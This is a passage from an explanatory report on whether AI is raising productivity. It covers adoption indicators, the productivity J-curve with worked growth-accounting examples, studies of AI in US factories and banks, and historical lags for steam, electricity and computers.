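| New iPhone apps | Monthly | 30,000–50,000 early in the year | About 100,000 in April |
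| ChatGPT Enterprise output (June 2025 = 1) | Occasional | 1 in June | 7 in March |
| S&P 500 companies scoring 4 or 5 | Yearly | 21% | Not yet available |

Ramp's series would have been the most informative in 2025, when adoption rose unevenly by about 20 points. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reported faster growth in October, and a month later Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported no growth. Neither month was a good guide to the following spring, so a forecaster should use at least three months of data before changing a forecast.

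By late 2026 the same series pointed to a slowdown. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported weaker growth in adoption in August, and the September rate was about the same as July's. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that spending still grew by 1.65% in October, to a new peak. If that pace continued, spending would grow by about 22% a year. Because prices were falling, use probably grew faster than spending.

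The Census series is harder to interpret because the question changed. Yu and colleagues report that adoption under the old wording grew by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4.0 points in the following year, so growth was speeding up before the change. Canadian data provide a rough check on what happened afterward. According to official figures that Agyekum cites, 6.1% of Canadian businesses used AI in making goods or providing services in the second quarter of 2024. The figure was 12.2% in the same quarter of 2025 and 19.2% in 2026.

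A forecaster who relied on conversion surveys would have had little reason to change an adoption forecast during 2025, when paid adoption among Ramp's businesses nearly doubled. Gartner's conversion rate hardly moved between 2019 and 2023, and Deloitte's latest main findings did not update its 25% figure.

The case for raising a forecast of economic effects was much weaker. Company filings showed no clear gain in revenue per employee, and the surge in new apps did not bring a similar increase in users. The most useful monthly figure for forecasting effects may be the number of downloads or ratings new apps collect in their first three months. If that figure began to rise along with the number of apps, more of the gain in coding would be reaching customers.

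## What is the productivity J-curve, and does AI follow it?

The productivity J-curve is a pattern in which measured productivity dips and then rises after firms invest in a new general-purpose technology. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attributed the pattern mainly to an error in economic statistics. If AI follows this pattern, the wide use and small gains reported so far in surveys and company filings are normal for this stage, and larger gains should come later. But a technology that never produces large gains could have the same early results.

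### How the statistics go wrong

The theory is meant to explain why technology seemed to advance quickly while productivity did not. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk about the same work, Syverson (2022) contrasted rapid progress in machine learning with a slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 in 27 of 32 mostly rich countries.

When the insurer in the earlier example buys software for its claims department, statisticians count the purchase as investment. But the insurer also pays its staff to redesign how they handle claims, train the clerks and organize old letters. This work creates intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. The insurer's accounts treat most of the spending on this work as a running cost, and the statistics record the hours worked but no output, so measured productivity falls. Some years later the trained clerks handle more claims per hour.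 The statistics then record the extra output but not the intangible capital that helped to produce it, so measured productivity rises by more than it should.

Growth accounting shows when each error is larger. Statisticians calculate growth in total factor productivity, S, as the part of output growth that capital and labour do not explain:

S = g_Y − (rK/Y) g_K − (wL/Y) g_L

Each g is a growth rate. Y is counted output, K is counted capital, r is the annual cost of using a unit of capital, L is hours worked and w is the hourly wage. So the two fractions are the shares of output that go to capital and to labour.

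Now suppose firms also own a stock U of uncounted intangible capital. They add I_U units to it each year, each unit is worth φ, and each unit in the stock earns r_U a year. In a simplified form of the theory, true productivity growth S* is

S* = S + (φI_U/Y) g_I − (r_U U/Y) g_U

where g_I is the growth rate of intangible investment. The first correction adds the output that statisticians missed, and the second subtracts the contribution of the capital they missed. When a technology is new, firms have little intangible capital but are investing more in it every year, so the first correction is larger and official growth is too low. Once investment levels off, the first correction disappears while the stock may still be growing, so official growth is too high.

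The first correction in the equation equals the yearly increase in uncounted investment as a share of output. In a $30 trillion economy, hiding one percentage point of growth this year would therefore take an extra $300 billion of uncounted investment, and hiding another point next year would take a further increase of about the same size. If half of output goes to workers' pay, the first $300 billion is worth about 48 minutes a week of every full-time worker's time. That is a lot of time for redesign and training, given that the executives in *Firm Data on AI* who used AI themselves averaged an hour and a half a week using it. The J-curve could more easily be hiding a few tenths of a point.

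### A company whose productivity never changes

A hypothetical company has 100 workers and no machines. Each year, a worker can produce either one unit of ordinary output or one unit of intangible capital. Each unit of intangible capital adds 0.2 units of output a year, starting the year after it is built, and never wears out.

| Year | Workers building intangible capital | Intangible capital at start of year | Counted output | Growth in measured productivity |
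|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 | −10% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 82 | −9% |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 86 | +5% |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 100 | +16% |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 112 | +12% |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 112 | 0% |

True productivity is the same every year. In year 2, for example, the company makes 82 units of ordinary output and 20 units of intangible capital. The total of 102 is what 100 workers and 10 units of intangible capital can produce. A statistician who sees only the workers and the ordinary output would report a productivity slump followed by a boom.

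The equation removes both. In year 4, measured productivity grows by 16.3%. Intangible investment halves, so the first correction is (20 ÷ 86) × −50% = −11.6%. The stock grows from 30 to 50, so the second is (6 ÷ 86) × 66.7% = 4.7%. True growth is 16.3% − 11.6% − 4.7% = 0.

About 12 of those 16 points come from workers who stop building and return to ordinary work. By the end of year 4, the company has produced 42 fewer units than it would have without the project, and at 12 extra units a year it breaks even in year 8.

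### The estimate for computers and software

Nobody records most intangible capital directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred its size from share prices. A company that investors value at far more than its buildings and equipment may own something valuable that its accounts leave out. If this excess value is largest at companies with a lot of software, some of it may come from the training and redesigned work that make the software useful.

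With this adjustment for computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. If that gap had built up over 20 years, official figures would have understated productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

In the invented company, by contrast, the official level ends up above the true one. The US result implies that in 2017, after decades of business computing, the early undercounting still outweighed any later overcounting. A continuing boom in software investment could explain this, because firms delay the stage when official growth is too high for as long as they keep expanding their uncounted investment. Forecasters can therefore use the theory to predict the shape of the curve, but not when the upswing will come.

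The method also depends on investors valuing companies correctly. A high share price can reflect a lack of competitors or overconfidence, and the calculation could wrongly count either as intangible capital. This would be a serious problem if someone applied the method to AI during a stock market bubble.

Young (2025) found an error in the opposite direction, concluding that official figures overstate productivity growth in industries that buy computer and electronic inputs. The estimated overstatement is about 0.3 percentage points for every 1% of spending that goes on such inputs. After correcting for it, Young found no link between the use of these inputs and productivity growth. The two errors have different causes, so both could be present at once. But if Young is right, some of the growth that people credit to computers never happened, which weakens the case for expecting similar growth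 from AI.

### AI in American factories

The most detailed evidence on AI itself comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper that Brynjolfsson co-wrote. The team helped the US Census Bureau write questions for a compulsory 2021 survey of factories and used the answers from about 28,500 of them. They also studied about 55,000 manufacturing firms using 2017 data on AI.

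All of this was before ChatGPT. About 23% of the factories used AI, for jobs such as spotting defects in product photographs, predicting when machines would need maintenance and forecasting sales. Factories that were only testing or piloting a technology such as machine vision did not count as users of it, so any losses came mostly from tools that were already past the stage where pilots are supposed to fail.

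McElheran and colleagues combined each factory's answers into an index of AI use. In a simple comparison, factories one standard deviation higher on the index had about 10% more value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and other bought inputs. The advantage disappeared once they adjusted for size and industry. When they also adjusted for buildings and equipment, factories that used more AI had 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

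The 1.33% could be misleading if struggling factories were more likely to adopt AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, found that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict its AI use. One estimate in the 2025 paper suggests that less productive factories used more AI two years later, but it could be due to chance.

### Where the 44% loss comes from

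McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the kind of factory that adopts it. An instrumental variable here is something that changes how much AI a factory uses but has no other connection with its productivity. They used whether the plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Most plant managers had held their jobs for more than five years, so the researchers thought firms were unlikely to have hired them for their AI skills.

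Factories whose managers did not report this barrier scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use. Their output per worker was also about 6% lower, or 0.064 in logarithms. If extra AI use is the only reason for the difference, the effect of one full standard deviation is

−0.064 ÷ 0.083 ≈ −0.77

which is a fall of about 54% in output per worker. For total factor productivity, the same method gives a fall of 44%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%. An earlier version of the study put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

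The 44% applies only to marginal adopters, the factories that use more AI only if they happen to have the expertise. They make up about 3% of the sample. A factory that expects large gains will hire experts if it has none, so the method leaves out the factories most likely to benefit. Compared with the average factory, marginal adopters more often belong to a firm with several sites, but they keep less of their information in digital form and are less often located at the firm's headquarters. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the 44% holds for all factories, let alone for offices.

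Dividing by 0.083 also multiplies the error from any flaw in the method by about 12. A poorly informed manager might not notice that the factory lacks AI expertise, and might also run the factory badly in other ways. If this made factories without the reported barrier 1% less productive, the estimate would show a productivity loss from AI of about 11%, even if AI had no effect.

McElheran and colleagues looked for this kind of flaw among workshops that make small custom orders and firms with a single factory, two groups where the manager's answer did not predict AI use. The answer had no clear link with productivity in either group, which is reassuring, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a direct effect as large as the original 6%.

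The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. A third method, which tracked the same firms between 2012 and 2017, found that productivity fell by about 1.9% for each standard deviation of AI use, much closer to the 1.33% estimate than to the 44% estimate.

### Real losses

McElheran and colleagues think most of the dip in the factories was real, unlike the dip in the invented company, which is only an error in the statistics. Using the instrumental variable again, they found that AI led factories to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. They estimated that each standard deviation of AI use reduced profit by about $11 million, roughly the average factory's annual profit.

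Factories at least 25 years old had the largest productivity losses. After adopting AI, many gave up routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that giving up these routines explains about half of the older factories' losses. MIT Sloan's summary of the earlier version puts the share at nearly a third, so this figure is also uncertain.

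Some real losses still fit the 2021 theory. When a factory makes fewer goods while it learns to use a new system, it in effect trades output for know-how, and the theory would count the lost output as intangible investment. Half-finished goods and forgotten management routines are harder to count as investment, and adding those losses back would make the official statistics less accurate.

Generative AI may have a shallower dip because firms can start using a chatbot without rebuilding a production line, and a failed trial does not stop a factory. The evidence from programming suggests smaller gains more than actual losses. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied AI coding tools at 718 firms and, like Demirer and colleagues, found that the gains in coding did not fully carry through to output. With AI agents, the cause was code review, where reviewers took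 longer and sent more changes back for revision. Firms would have to find new ways to check code, which is the kind of redesign the J-curve describes.

### Growth among the survivors

The evidence for the rising part of the curve is weaker. Among the 55,000 firms, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8% more, revenue by 0.5% more and output per worker by 0.34% more.

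These gains are small compared with the earlier losses. At 0.34% every four years, a firm would need about 22 years to recover the 1.9% it lost between 2012 and 2017. This estimate is rough because the 0.34% is for output per worker while the 1.9% also accounts for capital, and because growth might speed up later.

Young firms did better. McElheran and colleagues report that among younger businesses, output per worker grew by roughly 2% more with each additional standard deviation of AI use. But the effect in their equation shrinks with age, and 2% is the value for a firm about a year old. It falls to about 1.1% at age five, 0.3% at 25, and zero at about 46.

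All of these figures leave out firms that closed before 2021. In an invented example, 100 factories adopt AI and 100 similar ones do not, and all start with the same output:

| | Closed | Growth of survivors | Total output, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 5% | 84% |
| Non-adopters | 10 | 2% | 92% |

If AI users closed more often than other firms, a study of the survivors could find that AI raised growth even though the adopters as a group produced less. The paper does not show that AI users closed more often, but McElheran and colleagues warn that their later results probably have some upward bias and that the long-run effects could be "less rosy".

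The study also cannot show how long the dip lasted or when the gains began to outweigh the losses, because the data do not include the year each firm adopted AI. The same panel of about 55,000 firms shows both the fall between 2012 and 2017 and the growth from 2017 to 2021, but a firm that used AI in 2017 might have been in its first year or its fifth.

### A dip or a failure?

Suppose the invented company's intangible capital turns out to be worthless, perhaps because the AI tool it was meant to support never works:

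| Year | Counted output if the capital works | Counted output if it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 82 | 80 |
| 3 | 86 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 112 | 100 |

In year 1 the two companies look identical, so the likelihood ratio between success and failure is 1 and the dip should not change a forecast. In year 2 they differ by only two units, which a company's normal fluctuations could easily hide.

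Even the recovery is weak evidence of success, because output also rises at the failed company, by 12.5% in year 4, as its workers go back to their old jobs. The two companies become easy to tell apart only when the successful one passes its starting level, in year 5. Until then, both would answer no to a survey asking whether AI had raised their profit. The filings of S&P 500 companies are similarly ambiguous. Revenue per employee was lower at companies in the middle of Yu and colleagues' scale of AI use and about normal at the top, which could be the first part of a J-curve or a loss followed by a return to normal.

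Defenders of the J-curve can reply that the losses were concentrated in old factories, which had the most established routines to disrupt. If the technology simply did not work, it should have hurt young and old factories about equally. The losses were also smaller in factories that make a few products in large volumes, where prediction is easier, and in firms that were expanding into new markets. McElheran and colleagues had given reasons to expect the differences by age and strategy. They also estimate that factories became more productive when other factories in the same firm used AI, although this result relies on the same survey answers about expertise.

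McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that firms tend to grow faster once they have adjusted. The defenders can also point to computers, which took decades to raise productivity. This is a fair argument for patience, but the J-curve examples people remember are technologies that eventually succeeded.

The differences between factories are better evidence for the J-curve than the dip is, and they make it a more likely explanation than simple failure. But they mostly explain why some factories lost more than others. A technology could disrupt old factories for the reasons the theory gives and still never produce gains that make up for the losses.

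### A J-curve in banking?

Researchers sometimes call a result a J-curve when they have seen only a fall. In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) studied 809 US financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and estimated that adopting generative AI cut banks' return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 4.28 percentage points. Kikuchi explains this as a J-curve, in which strong banks spend heavily now to prepare for "future dominance".

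Return on equity measures profit, not productivity, and the estimate contains no upswing. A bank counts as an adopter when it mentions generative AI in its filings, which takes little effort and may come long before or after any real use. The analysis also treats ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the shock that triggered adoption, so part of the fall could have come before a given bank used the technology. Interest rates were also rising sharply at the time, which hurt some banks much more than others.

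Kikuchi expected large banks to suffer more because their computer systems are older and more complicated. Instead, smaller banks lost 5.17 points and larger ones 1.29, a difference Kikuchi attributed to economies of scale. If either outcome would have fitted the J-curve, this finding is a weak test of it.

### Has the upswing begun?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the United States was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his reasoning that the government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace, which implies more output per worker than previously estimated. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for the year at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade.

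The revised job figures can explain only a little of that. The revision of about 400,000 jobs is roughly a quarter of 1% of US employment, so it adds at most a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Brynjolfsson said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend, and that many businesses still hardly used AI. The Decoder notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

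Other economists doubted that AI was responsible. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that there might be a J-curve for AI and added, "Maybe not." Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, preferred a measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, labour productivity had grown by just 0.2% in a year. Federal Reserve economists, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far and thought that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warned that governments could make expensive mistakes if they counted on gains that had not arrived.

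Brynjolfsson's claim also fits awkwardly with his own theory. According to Carollo and colleagues, AI use is growing rapidly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. If those firms are about to start redesigning their work, uncounted investment should still be rising, and under the equation, official figures should understate growth. Measured productivity could still rise if AI were making workers much more productive immediately, but then the gain would not be a return on earlier investment. The claim fits the theory better if a few advanced firms have finished investing and are large enough to move the national average. Brynjolfsson does describe "a small cohort of power users" who have automated whole processes with AI agents.

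Imas uses the same theory in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* to suggest that the economy may still be on the falling part of the curve. Two economists can place the same country on opposite sides of the curve because national productivity alone does not show where it is. High growth can be mistaken for the harvest phase, and low growth for the investment phase.

### Predictions that could fail

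Brynjolfsson has made one prediction with a deadline, a bet with the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes the bet. It tests his optimism better than it tests the J-curve, because growth could pass 1.8% for reasons unrelated to AI, or the upswing could come in the 2030s, after he had lost.

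A better test would measure the investment that official statistics leave out. Companies could record how many hours they spend on training, redesigning work and organising data for AI. The J-curve and a disappointing technology imply different results:

| What to measure | If AI follows a J-curve | If AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on training and redesign | Rise first, then level off as productivity climbs | Rise first, then fall as companies give up |
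| Productivity of adopters, including those that close | Eventually passes that of similar non-adopters | At best returns to its old level |
| Firms that invested most in redesign | Gain most later | Gain no more than others |
| Companies that adopt later | Have smaller dips, if they can copy what others learned | Have similar dips |

The first row is the easiest to check early. If companies are spending hardly any time on redesign, they are making little hidden investment that could explain a lack of gains today. To check the second row, researchers would have to record when each company adopted AI and keep it in the sample if it closes, which the factory study could not do.

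Defenders also need to say in advance how long the dip should last. For the insurer's letter-drafting tool, a reasonable limit might be three years after the main training and redesign are finished. If the insurer were still no more productive than similar insurers without the tool by then, it should stop counting its spending as an investment.

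## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

Economists who expect AI to pay off late usually cite three earlier general-purpose technologies. In round numbers, steam engines took 80 years to raise British productivity noticeably, electricity took 40 years in American factories, and computers took 25 to 45 years, depending on the starting date:

| Technology | Starting date | Wide use | Clear rise in productivity |
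|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1712, or 1769 for James Watt's improved engine | Level with water power in 1830 | After 1850 |
| Electricity in US factories | 1883 | Half of the power that drove machines by 1919 | 1920s |
| Computers in the US | Early 1950s, or 1971 for the microprocessor | 1980s and 1990s | After 1995 |

The causes of the delay differed from case to case. For electricity and computers, some researchers doubt that there was much of a delay.

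### Steam

Thomas Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, but they burned so much coal that few other businesses wanted them. James Watt patented a more efficient engine in 1769. Even so, Britain got more power from water than from steam until 1830.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated steam's effect on output per worker by adding two parts. Workers had more steam power to help them, and each unit of power became cheaper. The first part is

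contribution of extra steam power = engines' share of national income × growth in steam power per worker

From 1760 to 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income. Steam therefore contributed about 0.004 percentage points to annual productivity growth (0.1% × 4.3%). From 1870 to 1910, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but the engines' share of income had risen to 2.2%, so steam contributed about 0.09 points.

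For the second part, Crafts multiplied the fall in the yearly cost of a horsepower by the number of horsepower in use. Between 1870 and 1910, the inflation-adjusted cost fell from £7.90 to £4.00. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which comes to 0.05 percentage points a year over 40 years.

Railways add a third source of growth from 1830 onwards:

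| Period | Stationary engines (points a year) | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's delay was mostly technical. In a cotton mill near Manchester, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water was often cheaper. High-pressure engines used much less coal, but textile mills could not run them economically until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. By 1870 the yearly cost had fallen to £8. It made sense for mill owners to keep their water wheels in 1820, so steam is a better precedent for the view that weak models stall AI pilots than for the view that slow organisations do.

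Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years from Watt's engine. In the published version of the paper, Crafts (2004) dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt. Neither figure includes indirect benefits, such as allowing manufacturers to gather in cities. Crafts thinks these benefits were also larger after 1850. If so, including them would not make the gains appear earlier.

### Electricity

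In a factory of the 1880s, one steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected each machine to a shaft. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

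American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Switching to a motor saved little money because fuel or purchased power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. A factory that cut its energy bill by a quarter would lower its total costs by less than 1%.

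In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Larger gains came when they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. By 1901, factories were reporting 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from engineers at technical meetings, so they probably over-represent successes, much as published AI case studies do.

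By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to replace other systems for nearly all large tools. But factories still widely used group motors through the First World War, and some engineers defended them as late as 1926. Individual motors needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity, because each had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and many small factories could not electrify until utilities offered them cheap power. In 1962 a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with an electric motor.

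David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that owners had little reason to scrap factories that still worked. Many waited until the investment boom of the 1920s, when they could design new plants around electricity. Productivity then rose very quickly:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machines |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
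| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Electricity was only one cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial workers' inflation-adjusted hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully, keeping workers longer and reorganising their jobs. Studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing to electrification.

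The economic historian Paul David made this story famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He pointed out that people in 1990 were about as far from the first microprocessors as people in 1900 had been from the first power stations. In 1900 the productivity gains from electricity were still two decades away, so he thought it was too early to give up on computers.

### Did factories really wait 40 years?

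Two newer studies find gains from electricity without such a long wait. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses US census figures for industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far, so factories near hydroelectric plants got it sooner. Industries that already used a lot of power had more to gain from it. The study compares these industries with others in the same county and checks whether the gap grew faster within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant.

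Fiszbein and colleagues found that by 1920, output per worker in power-intensive industries, relative to other industries, had grown about 10% more near power plants than elsewhere. The difference was already visible in 1900. When they ignored geography and compared only industries, they found the familiar long lag. They conclude that productivity rose quickly where power was cheap, even though the gains came slowly to the country as a whole.

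The lag here also depends on the starting date. Fiszbein and colleagues date electricity's arrival in manufacturing to about 1900, which makes the local lag close to zero. Counted from the first factory motor in 1883, it is 17 years. The census figures they used come only once a decade, so they could have missed a dip of a few years. Some of the gain may also have come from cheaper energy.

In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) followed individual cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%, compared with mills that did not. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water, which supports the older view that redesign mattered. The 10% and 9% estimates are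 averages over all the years after a mill electrified, and the state did not ask mills for the value of their output until 1912, so the study is better evidence of how much mills gained than of how soon.

National productivity can rise slowly even when each factory that adopts a technology gains quickly. Suppose every factory becomes 10% more productive as soon as it electrifies, and that the share of output from electrified factories equals the share of electric power in the table above. Manufacturing productivity would then be 0.5% higher in 1899, 2.5% in 1909, 5.3% in 1919 (36 years after the first factory motor) and 7.8% in 1929.

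Switching to electricity cannot by itself explain the productivity growth of the 1920s. In the example, the switch adds about 2% to productivity over the decade, whereas David and Wright cite an actual rise of 76%. If electrification caused even a quarter of that rise, most of its contribution must have come from redesigned factories and new plants.

The lesson for AI depends on why electricity took so long to raise productivity. If the main reason was that power lines reached factories slowly, electricity's history gives little reason to expect companies that already have AI to wait decades for gains. In that case, they should be seeing gains by now, but nine in ten executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported none. If most of the gain instead required a new kind of factory, those executives' companies may be at the same stage as the Connecticut mill with one large motor.

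### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

David thought the economy was in a long transition, as it had been with electricity. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, had a simpler explanation, that computers were too small a part of the economy to have much effect. Triplett (1998) lists this argument first among the proposed solutions to the paradox.

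Sichel's later figures for 1987 to 1993 show how it works. Computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national output and its quantity grew by about 17% a year. Software earned 0.7% and grew by about 15%. The formula used for steam then gives

(0.9% × 17%) + (0.7% × 15%) ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

At that size, computers could hardly have transformed the statistics, however well companies used them. David accepted the arithmetic but objected that it explains only why computers did not raise growth much, not why growth had collapsed.

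The statistics already showed some productivity gains from computers among the companies that made them, but not among the companies that bought them. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, computer makers accounted for less than 3% of private GDP in the 1980s but a third of the growth in US total factor productivity. They were producing much better machines at lower prices.

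Productivity growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s. The figures below come from an updated estimate by Oliner and Sichel, which Crafts reproduces. Information technology here includes computers, software and communications equipment.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | From using more information technology | From making it more efficiently | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
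| 1974–1990 | 1.36 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Information technology accounts for the whole acceleration, because the contribution from everything else hardly changed. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) had earlier put technology's share at about two-thirds. In the updated figures, about two-fifths of technology's extra contribution came from making the equipment more efficiently. An AI boom could similarly raise productivity at chip makers well before it does at insurers.

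The table also casts doubt on the long lag. Information technology was already adding 0.68 points a year in 1974–1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Part of that difference comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts estimates that removing this effect would lower the figure only to about 0.5. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) therefore considered the contribution relatively large even before 1995. Crafts later suggested that the true paradox might be that people had expected so much.

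Computers' contribution to growth can be larger than steam's and still too small to explain much, because the two comparisons use different standards. A contribution of 0.5 points would have been large in Britain in 1850, when steam added less than 0.4. In the United States in the 1980s, a contribution of that size was easy to miss because growth from other sources had fallen by more. A forecaster who predicts when AI will "show up" in productivity should say whether that means a measurable contribution or a visible acceleration, since for computers the two came at least 20 years apart.

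### What three cases can support

History does support a limited claim, that small early gains do not rule out large later ones. It gives much less help with dates. Counting from Watt's engine, the first factory motor and the microprocessor, the lags are 81, 36 and 24 years. If they were a random sample, and the logarithms of such lags followed a bell curve, a forecaster could calculate a range for the next one:

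m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the average of the natural logarithms (3.72), s is their standard deviation (0.62), n is the number of cases (3), and t is 4.30 for 95% confidence. In years, the range is about 2 to 890. Even the middle half of the distribution runs from 23 to 74 years.

The sample is also biased. People remember steam, electricity and computers because they succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often a disappointing technology later recovers. David compares the excitement about computers with the early atomic age, when enthusiasts promised electricity too cheap to meter. An investor in 1960 could have used the history of the dynamo to argue for patience with nuclear power, but nuclear electricity still isn't too cheap to meter.

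David and Wright warned against using the dynamo to predict the computer's path. They thought the history showed it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that a productivity surge had to follow. They also worried that economists were adding too many inventions to the list of general-purpose technologies, which at that time ran from the waterwheel to lasers. A longer list would provide more data on how long technologies take to raise productivity, but the estimate would then depend on who chose the technologies.

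### Are the lags getting shorter?

Whether the lags show a trend depends on the start date chosen for computers. They shorten from 81 years for steam to 36 for electricity and 24 for computers, but if we count from 1951, when businesses first used computers, the last lag is 44 years, longer than the one for electricity.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, uses much more data, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies sooner than older ones. This is good evidence that inventions now reach countries faster, but weaker evidence about productivity, because the lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most firms use it well.

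Britain's experience with electricity shows that widespread adoption does not guarantee rapid productivity growth. British factories electrified later than American ones but caught up by the end of the 1930s because they could copy a finished system. Yet their total factor productivity grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with more than 5% in the United States in the 1920s. David and Wright think American factories benefited from experience with high wages and from a supply of high-school graduates whom employers could easily train.

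Generative AI has reached people quickly. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. They compare this with about 20% for the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and about 20% for the personal computer three years after IBM introduced its model. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a personal computer was expensive, while anyone with an internet connection can try a chatbot for free.

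AI adoption looks more modest when measured by hours of use. In the same survey, people used generative AI for at most 3.5% of working hours, which is similar to electric motors' share of factory power in 1899. AI took two years to reach that level and electricity took 16, though an hour in which someone uses a chatbot is not really comparable to a machine that runs on electricity all day.

### Why AI might be faster, and why it might not

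AI avoids much of the delay that factories faced in getting electricity. Damron found that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but beyond that distance being closer made no difference. An insurer's clerks already have the computers and internet connection that AI tools need. Corporations were also much more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, mainly because they had more capital. A small firm can now rent an AI tool by the month.

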